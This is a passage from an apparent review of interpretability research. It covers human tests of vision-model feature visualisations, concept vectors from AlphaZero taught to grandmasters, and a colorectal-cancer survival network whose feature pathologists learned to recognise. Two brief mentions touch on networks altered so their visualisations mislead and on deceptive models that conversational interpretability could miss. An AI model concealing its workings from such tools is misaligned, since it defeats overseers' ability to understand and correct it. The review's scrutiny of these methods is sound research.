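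The program's success also casts doubt on what the human task measures. The program only checks which photograph looks more like the examples, without identifying or describing a feature, yet this explains nearly all of what can be explained in the human scores. People may be doing much the same. If so, a high score means that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, which doesn't show that people understand what the unit detects. A unit like the high-low frequency detectors would probably score badly because a microphone and a hummingbird's head don't look alike, even though the rule is easy to apply once somebody has stated it.

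Methods that score written descriptions, like the one Chiaburu and colleagues used on vision models, come closer to testing this. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), most of these methods follow a procedure that OpenAI introduced in 2023 for language models. A later version from the research group EleutherAI costs about 150 times less. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the evaluation data could inflate the scores.

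### Directions instead of units

All the human experiments described so far tested single units, many of which are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the images that activate it most are a confusing mix, so people's errors may come from the choice of units rather than from the pictures.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on this question with 481 people. The researchers took 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each unit, they also found a direction in the same layer by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the images that most activated the unit. Some participants saw images for the units and others saw images for the directions. People predicted the directions' behaviour better than the units' in every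 experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers, where units would be expected to mix more concepts. People found ResNet-50 easier to interpret than VGG16, but only when they judged directions.

This supports the circuits researchers' view that features are directions and that single units are often the wrong place to look for them. The comparison may slightly favour the directions, because the images for each one came from a pool that already activated the matching unit strongly. Colin and colleagues chose factorisation over sparse autoencoders, partly because it is more stable, so the result may not apply to the dictionaries most researchers now use. In a small exploratory analysis with the automated score, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

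*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the 2026 study of sparse autoencoder features in six vision models, first tested the matching task itself. It repeated the task but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images and choose the other one. On the original task, people had scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, which made the ResNet-50 look slightly easier to interpret. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for the ResNet-50 and 26 points above it for the transformer, which reverses the order.

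The study therefore replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. For each feature, participants saw a visualisation, nine dataset examples and maps of where the feature was active in them. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers found its percentile p, the share of the photograph in which the feature was less active than at that point. They compared it with m, the percentile of the average activation. A click above the average scores

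50 + 50 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

A click at the average scores 50, and one at the peak scores 100. If the average is at the 70th percentile and a person clicks at the 91st, the score is 50 + 50 × 0.21/0.30 = 85. The table gives the typical results.

| Model | Trained on | Clicking score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
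| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People can evidently locate many sparse autoencoder features in photographs they have never seen. Their scores are probably somewhat inflated, since a person who simply clicks on the main object will often be right. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them, and their descriptions of the same feature agreed least with one another. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether they do. This matters wherever researchers have judged legibility by looking.

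The best predictor of the scores was how concentrated a feature's activity was. People could see what a feature was responding to when it fired in one small area, but had to guess when it spread over half the photograph. The correlation comes from only six models, so it could have other explanations. DINOv3 does fit it, since its training encourages local features and it scored well above DINOv2.

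### Whether networks treat the pictures like photographs

The experiments show that feature visualisations inform people less than photographs do, but not why. One possible reason is that a synthetic image excites a unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. More importantly, they also asked whether visualisations are reliable in networks that nobody has tampered with.

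They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one label and there is no doubt about what it should respond to. If the picture made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. For each earlier layer, the researchers listed the activations for two images and calculated the rank correlation r between the lists. They rescaled the result:

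similarity = (r for picture and photograph − r for unrelated photographs) / (r for photographs of the same class − r for unrelated photographs).

A score of 1 means the network processes the synthetic cat and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs. A score of 0 means it processes them no more similarly than it processes a cat photograph and a pizza photograph.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but argue that it should match them in the middle layers, where Olah's group found detectors for parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

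That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A cartoon of a cat would probably also activate many early units differently from a photograph, but it would still tell a person what the unit at the end was for. The check shows that the picture can reach the last layer by an unusual route, not that it depicts the wrong thing. It also covers only units at the end of the network. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are much closer to the pixels, and their dataset examples, drawings and weights all agree with the visualisations. The result is most worrying for units in high layers, where there is the least evidence of other kinds.

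The paper's theoretical part asks what the strongest and weakest images could ever reveal about a unit. It treats the unit as a function f that turns an image into a number, and supposes that a person knows the images with the highest and lowest activation and the two activations themselves. The person must then predict f for any other image. Always guessing halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than

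(f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of predicting a unit's response from its pictures can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range. For every function, there is another of the same general type with exactly the same strongest and weakest images. The pictures therefore give the same prediction for both, and it will be off by at least that much for one of them.

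An example with a single grey pixel shows the reason. Let x be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two units:

| Brightness x | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units respond most to white and least to black, so their visualisations are the same white pixel and black pixel, and people cannot tell from them which unit is which. But mid-grey almost fully activates unit A and hardly affects unit B.

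The proof covers neural networks in general, and it still holds if one knows that the activation only rises as each pixel gets brighter, as in the example. Accurate prediction is possible only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. Units whose activation can change only slowly as the image changes are a partial exception, because a person can at least tell whether an image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The fragility of the curve detectors suggests that real units don't meet this condition.

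The proof shows that a misleading twin exists for every unit, but not that training ever produces one. The 82% in the first matching experiment shows that real units are much more predictable than the worst case. In the harder version of that experiment, visualisations became nearly useless, as one would expect from the theory. A fairly simple remedy, in principle, is a tuning curve, which measures the activation at many points between the extremes and would immediately tell unit A from unit B.

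### What the pictures were meant for

Olah and his co-authors never proposed relying on visualisations alone. In 2017 they wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", a sentence that Geirhos and colleagues quote. The circuits researchers used the pictures alongside dataset examples and weights to form hypotheses, which they then tested in other ways. A defender of the method can argue that the experiments tested only one of the researchers' tools, in isolation and with people unfamiliar with it.

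In the 2021 test, participants who saw both visualisations and dataset examples did no better than those who saw only one of the two. Expertise didn't help much either, but the experts in the 2020 study only had to be familiar with visualisation or with convolutional networks, which requires much less knowledge than studying InceptionV1 for years. The tests therefore count against the idea that the pictures are self-explanatory, but they don't measure how well Cammarata or Olah could predict the behaviour of a unit they had worked on.

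The pictures are easier to defend as a source of hypotheses. Those of high-low frequency detectors puzzled the people who first saw them, and it took drawings and an analysis of the weights to settle what the units did. But a picture that suggests the right idea only some of the time can be very useful to someone who will check the idea. Geirhos and colleagues take nearly the same position. They recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and always in combination with other methods. The disagreement is therefore mostly about papers that print a striking visualisation without further evidence.

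Another mismatch is that the Tübingen tests averaged each InceptionV1 unit's activation over the whole image, whereas the circuits work describes what a unit does at one position. A photograph with a single perfect curve in one corner may produce a lower average activation than one full of faint, wavy texture, so someone who correctly believed that the unit detects curves could choose the wrong photograph. The clicking task largely avoids this problem.

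None of these experiments showed participants a unit's circuit, meaning the earlier units that feed into it and the weights of those connections. Nor did any experiment test whether participants could apply a description in words, such as "fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right". For an unfamiliar feature, that sort of help might matter more than better pictures.

The participants also had no chance to learn a unit through practice. In the 2023 experiment, each person saw 40 units once each, so they could not apply the feedback on an answer to the same unit again. People learning birdwatching or radiology see the same categories hundreds of times, with corrections, before they can recognise them reliably. A few seconds with nine pictures can show whether a feature is obvious, but these tests cannot distinguish a feature that takes weeks to learn from one that nobody could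 learn.

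## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Most people can already recognise what an image classifier recognises, so reading its features correctly may teach them nothing. Chess programs have long played better than any human, so a concept read out of one could be new even to a world champion. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts in DeepMind's self-taught chess program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. This is the most direct attempt so far at what Olah called microscope AI.

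The network in this case takes chess positions as input, not photographs. The method also finds directions in a layer's activations without tracing the circuits that produce or use them. It therefore tests the hope behind the circuits program, that people can learn concepts found in neural networks, more than it tests the program's techniques.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure then explores continuations, using the network to choose which to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions.

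McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network encodes ideas that chess players already have. They used concepts that a program can calculate, such as king safety and the freedom of the pieces to move. Some came from the handwritten evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, and 116 were their own. For each concept c and each layer, they fitted a linear probe,

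c(position) ≈ w · z + b,

where z is the layer's activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero.

The probes predicted many of the concepts well on 30,000 positions that were not used to fit them. They did much worse when applied to the raw board or to a network with random weights, so training had made this information easier to extract. The piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations also converged on roughly those that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

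But the probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either choose moves or calculate features that were not on their list. They also looked for features without using a list, by factorising the activations, but left most of the factors from later layers unexplained. They end their paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

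A linear probe can only test for a concept that someone has already supplied. The standard concept vector has the same limitation. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe the method in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, finds the flat boundary that best separates their activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to it.

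*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a more recent study by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, also found that familiar concepts are easier to read in the earlier layers. It examined a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes distinguished positions with and without a concept, such as a well-placed knight, with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper describes the later layers as "alien", but a failed probe shows only that the concept is no longer easy to read there.

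Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. They report a 10–20% drop in accuracy, though their individual results fall by one to twelve percentage points. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead measures which of the Stockfish concepts would increase if a chess network played each layer's preferred moves. This comes closer to showing what a layer does with a concept than testing whether a probe can find it.

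### The line AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead of human labels. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many lines, or sequences of moves by both sides. If a concept underlies the plan in the chosen line, it should be more strongly active along that line than along one the search rated worse.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they looked for positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the rating system used for chess players, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, they then looked for a vector v that solves

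minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j.

Here z⁺ₜ is a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is its activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after j moves. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The optimisation problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours.

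Take a layer with three units, one rejected line and two moves:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After the second move | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The constraint, read literally, allows a vector of zeros, so the example requires the chosen line to win by a margin of at least 1. The vector (1, 1, 1) meets this requirement with a margin of 2 after each move, but its entries add up to 3. The best solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which has a margin of exactly 1 after each move and a total of 0.5. It gives the second and third units zero weight because neither is consistently more active along the chosen line.

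Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reversed the inequality for these plans, so that the concept is less active along the chosen line.

The researchers concentrated on two late layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions that the activations filled. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games filled 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The raw positions showed no such difference (728 against 730), so the difference in layer 19 doesn't come simply from AlphaZero reaching a wider variety of positions. But counting directions can't show whether the extra ones are useful for playing chess.

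### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Layer 19 has 16,384 units, far more than the number of moves in any line, so many vectors could separate a single plan from its alternatives. Most would describe nothing beyond that one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each vector was useful on other positions, with an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student:

1. Find other positions in which the vector satisfies the same inequalities. Schut and colleagues call these prototypes.
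2. Choose the latest version of the network from AlphaZero's training that picks the same best move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train this student to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test how often the two agree on the remaining prototypes.

This procedure eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. With the remaining vectors, the student needed only 50 passes through a small set of positions to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

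For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less, even when the test positions were also random. The prototypes were therefore good teaching material, but some of what students learned from them was not specific to the concept. The same could be true of people who study the prototypes.

To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues approximated each vector in two ways, using the k main directions of the activations from human games and then those from AlphaZero's games. The score is the difference between the two errors:

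novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AlphaZero‖².

If human games leave an error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's games leave 0.36, the score is 0.28. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 would pass the teachability test and about 17 would pass both tests.

The novelty score measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to carry out under time pressure. Schut and colleagues similarly note that AlphaZero aims for the best move, while people also play to exploit an opponent's limited time and energy.

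### Four grandmasters and their scores

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four after it. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

First the grandmasters solved a set of puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last set at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

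| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, which would be right if the seven correct answers were out of 16 rather than 15. All four players improved, but if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16.

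The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance could have shifted the average. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain is still more than two standard errors above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

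### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle White had to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and it retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

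Chess players have long known how to provoke a small weakness like this. The surprise is in how AlphaZero's line uses it.

After the bishop's retreat, Black castles. White's knight captures on d4, a pawn takes it back, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's line of attack on the queen. White leaves the queen under attack and captures the knight with a pawn, then takes the bishop after it captures the queen. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. White gets no immediate win and continues to develop the other pieces. According to AlphaZero's calculations, White stands better. The pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there.

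The solution to another puzzle for the same concept is a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. In one line, it prepares White to advance a pawn from in front of the king to a square where Black's queen can take it with check. The grandmaster missed this move too, but after seeing AlphaZero's analysis called it "useful" because it stops a knight move and protects a pawn. The player called the later pawn advance "not natural". Elsewhere in the study, players described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very complicated", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

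The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The player's comments show an understanding of AlphaZero's reasons in a particular position, but do not establish that the player grasped what the positions have in common. The researchers describe the concept as a quiet move that improves the placement of a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They acknowledge that this description may not capture the concept, and that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious.

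They also built a graph of how often AlphaZero's concepts and familiar ones occur together. The graph linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but those aims are so common in chess that they hardly distinguish it from other concepts.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The biggest gap in the study is that it had no control group for the grandmasters, so nobody can say how much of their improvement depended on the concept vectors. The test with student networks had a good comparison, since some of those networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles that had no concept in common, then taken the same final test.

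Practice alone might have improved the players' scores. By the last set, they had solved a dozen or more puzzles of the same kind and seen the answers. They may have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet one that seemed wrong, which would help even if they had learned nothing about any particular concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players this strong routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious, so they are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but the first player's jump from no correct answers to five suggests that there was room to adjust to the puzzles. The researchers also list differences in difficulty and "overthinking" as possible influences. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference in difficulty between the two sets, but with only four puzzles per concept in each set, chance could still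 make one set a good deal harder.

The answers also measured agreement with AlphaZero. Its moves are very strong, so agreeing with it more often should usually mean better chess, but a player could also come to agree more often by learning its style. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that some of this style is accidental. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times and compared how each network answered a common opening. Two networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%, though grandmasters consider it about as good as the main alternative. A concept vector from one AlphaZero network may similarly reflect a preference specific to that network. Schut and colleagues do not report looking for their concepts in separately trained networks.

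The researchers chose chess partly because Elo ratings measure playing strength well, but they did not follow the players' later games. A handful of lessons would probably change a world champion's rating too little to detect. Testing the same players on new puzzles several months later would be more practical and would show whether they had retained anything.

The study had few participants because, the researchers argue, only experts at the limit of human knowledge are likely to be able to learn what lies beyond it. Those experts had little time, and the researchers preferred to try many concepts because they couldn't predict which ones people would learn. They call for a larger study and suggest letting players test their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson.

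The claims also became more cautious between versions. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge "can be successfully learned from" and called the result an important first milestone. An abstract of the 2025 paper on their Oxford research group's website describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept. That description is fair because the study shows that four exceptional players agreed more often with AlphaZero after studying its solutions, but it can't show that the concept vectors were the reason.

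AlphaZero's code is proprietary, but Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters. Other researchers could also repeat the search for concept vectors on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

### New words and conversations

Schut and colleagues deliberately taught the grandmasters through examples, without naming or defining the concepts. They did this because chess players often learn from themed puzzles, and any description in existing words would make a new concept resemble old ones. But a player who has learned a concept this way cannot easily pass it on, and nobody can check whether two players have learned the same thing.

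In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. To demonstrate this, they gave a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. The words helped people control the model but didn't teach them a concept they lacked.

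The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study couldn't ask why a different move was wrong. Been Kim, who worked on that study, and others have since proposed that models teach people through conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agentic interpretability" for a dialogue in which a language model tracks what a person knows and adapts its explanations. The paper's example is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37" through questions and puzzles made for that player.

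The paper proposes this approach but reports no experiment with players. Kim and colleagues concede that the approach suits cooperative models and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the lesson. They suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for others to check, and that researchers could alter its internal activations during the conversation to see whether its explanations stay consistent.

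*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a language model's fluent explanation may not reflect the calculation that produced its answer. In chess, the explanation also usually comes from a different program than the one that chose the move.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how good such explanations are. They gave eight language models some positions that followed Stockfish's best move and others that followed a weaker one. The models had to explain the difference with a rule that a computer could check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". Press and Golubev then tested each rule on 24 new positions: eight that kept the advantage, eight that followed the weaker move, and eight that began like the first group but lost the advantage through a later mistake. Each rule's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

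When asked directly, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. Many of their rules described a detail of the board that stayed the same after the advantage was gone. Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of general rules, keeping those that held more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Explanations chosen from these collections averaged between 17% and 30%.

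Even the better scores are low. Random answers would average about 35%, because they would get about half of each group right and the score is the lowest of three groups' results, usually about three out of eight. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they give little reason to trust any single explanation. Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in about 60% of 232 comparisons, with a margin of error that includes 50%. The study did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's play, and Press and Golubev note that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

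### What reading the activations adds

People can also learn from a superhuman program by studying its moves, without access to its network's activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research finding that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, introduced moves that broke with tradition. Chess players have also identified patterns in AlphaZero's games, such as its tendency to push a pawn at the edge of the board towards the opponent's king.

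Activations can be used to group positions by how AlphaZero represents them rather than by how they look. A player who studies AlphaZero's games will notice patterns that fit ideas the player already has, and someone who asks a model for an explanation has to know what to ask about. A concept vector can link moves that few people would teach together, such as a bishop move in the opening and a queen move twelve moves later. It also comes from the program that chose the moves, whereas a language model's explanation of them might be invented.

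A vector comes with no explanation, but conversation with a model might supply one. The model could describe the positions a vector selects, and researchers could check whether the description predicts which new positions the vector will select. The AlphaZero study lacks such a test of legibility. Researchers could also test whether the vectors help people learn by having one group of strong players study puzzles grouped by vector while another studies the same number of AlphaZero's surprising moves in no particular order. If both groups improved equally, the players would have learned from AlphaZero's moves, and reading its activations would have added nothing.

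## Features of medical images taught to people

The chess study measured how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, so they could have raised their scores by learning the program's habits. Medical images allow a stricter check. If people learn a sign of dangerous cancer from a network, researchers can check whether patients with that sign die sooner, without using the network.

### A group of image patches linked to early death

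After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, a pathologist examines thin stained slices of it under a microscope. The tumour's stage depends largely on how deep it has grown and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. Patients at the same stage can have very different outcomes, and doctors want to know which of them need more treatment. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival directly from the slides. The training data recorded how long each patient lived and whether the cancer caused their death, but not which parts of the tissue mattered.

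The network takes small square patches of a patient's tumour and returns a risk score f. Training makes the following fraction as large as possible for every patient i who died of the cancer:

e^f(i) / Σ e^f(j),

where the sum covers patient i and everyone known to have lived at least as long. The fraction is the probability, according to the scores, that patient i would be the next to die. If three patients remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.67 when the first one dies and only 0.09 when the third one does.

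Wulczyn and colleagues tested the network on 1,239 patients whose slides they had kept out of training. Given one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who didn't, the network scored the first higher 70% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.70 (guessing gives 0.5). On 738 more recent patients, the AUC was 0.69. Standard facts such as age, tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes accounted for only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the scores didn't just repeat what pathologists already record.

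To find out what else the scores reflected, the researchers did the following:

1. They took a second network, trained to judge how similar ordinary photographs are, and used it to turn 100,000 tumour patches into lists of numbers. Patches that look alike get similar lists.
2. They sorted the lists into 200 groups with a standard method called k-means. It places 200 centres among the lists, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
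3. For every patient, they calculated the percentage of tumour patches that fell into each group.
4. They fitted a weighted sum of these percentages to the survival network's scores.

The 200 percentages accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores in the first set of patients and 80% in the second. The group with the highest average risk score averaged 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest, and its patches showed small clusters of abnormal cancer cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this group the tumor adipose feature. The percentage of a patient's patches in this group predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

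This kind of reading differs from the one intended in the circuits program. The group came from a network that had never been trained on tissue, and the survival network only supplied the risk scores that made the group interesting. Nobody examined the survival network's units, directions or weights. The tumor adipose feature may therefore be a good proxy for something the survival network calculates without being one of its parts. The variation the groups don't explain could also include patterns too faint for people to see.

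### Teaching pathologists to see it

Five people, who all co-wrote the 2021 paper, then learned to recognise the feature. They studied 50 patches from the group and practised on 50 more, with the computer's labels as feedback. They then judged 200 new patches, half of which came from the group. The two pathologists matched the computer's labels on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the three non-pathologists on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5%.

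So people can recognize the feature, at least those who already knew the project well. But the test did not measure whether a person's scores for the feature predict patients' outcomes. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with eight and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, studied and discussed the example patches and calibrated their judgments on some of the hospital's old cases. Each then examined every patient's slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing what had happened to the patient, and recorded whether the feature was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

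They gave the same one of the four answers in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since most tumours don't have the feature widely. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each called a random fifth of the tumours "widespread" would agree 68% of the time. Correcting the observed 90% agreement for chance gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, the value that L'Imperio and colleagues report. This compares well with agreement on signs that pathologists have used for decades. For cancer cells invading small vessels, the studies their paper cites found values of 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides.

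The pathologists resolved their disagreements together, and the final scores predicted survival. The table shows death rates relative to those of patients without the feature, adjusted for stage.

| Extent of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 2.29 |

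Of the 63 patients with the widespread feature, 40 (63%) died within six years, compared with 71 (36%) of the other 195. The death rate remained higher after further adjustment for age, sex, tumour grade and several other factors.

The evidence is weaker than the bottom row suggests. In the main planned analysis, L'Imperio and colleagues counted the feature as present if it was in several places or widespread. Patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of the others, a statistically significant difference. For deaths from the cancer itself the ratio was 1.86, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, which includes no effect. Only 36 patients had a recorded death from the cancer, so any estimate for those deaths is imprecise. The whole effect seems to come from the widespread cases, and a future study should set that threshold in advance.

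Google's blog post *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this, to the company's knowledge, the "first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning". Google paid for part of the study and employed seven of the researchers, though the published paper states that Google's researchers had no access to the complete data. Google's claim is mostly fair. Pathologists could always see fat and cancer cells, but they learned that this combination was worth recording. The study didn't test whether recording it leads to better treatment decisions.

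### Pathologists had noticed something similar

Around the same time, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, found a very similar sign by looking at slides, without using a neural network. They record whether cancer cells touch fat cells at the tumour's edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signs, and several of the researchers behind the tumor adipose feature took part.

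They reviewed 175 patches that the computer had assigned to the feature. They saw direct contact in 67% of them, including all 25 of the most typical, and in none of the 125 patches outside the group. Some of the mismatches were computer errors, such as in patches where nerve tissue or inflammation resembled cancer cells. This might partly explain why the pathologists in the 2021 test agreed with the computer less often than the non-pathologists did.

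Reitsam and colleagues next examined 138 tumours without direct contact and found the computer's feature in 45 of them. Those 45 patients did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. This result is not conclusive, because the sample is small and overall survival was slightly worse in patients with the feature. But it suggests that the contact itself accounts for most of the risk, and that the pathologists' definition is better than the one derived from the network.

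There is now much more evidence for direct contact than for the original feature. A meta-analysis by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, found that patients with direct contact died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of other patients, based on seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. All the studies were retrospective, and two of the four authors had helped to develop the sign.

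Because the two approaches agree, the feature is much more likely to be true of the disease and not just of one network. The agreement also makes the network's contribution less special, because people found nearly the same thing without it. An earlier study by Kather and colleagues had already linked fat tissue on slides to poor outcomes, according to the review *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis*. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first discovered by a deep-learning model that had entered routine practice.

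### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

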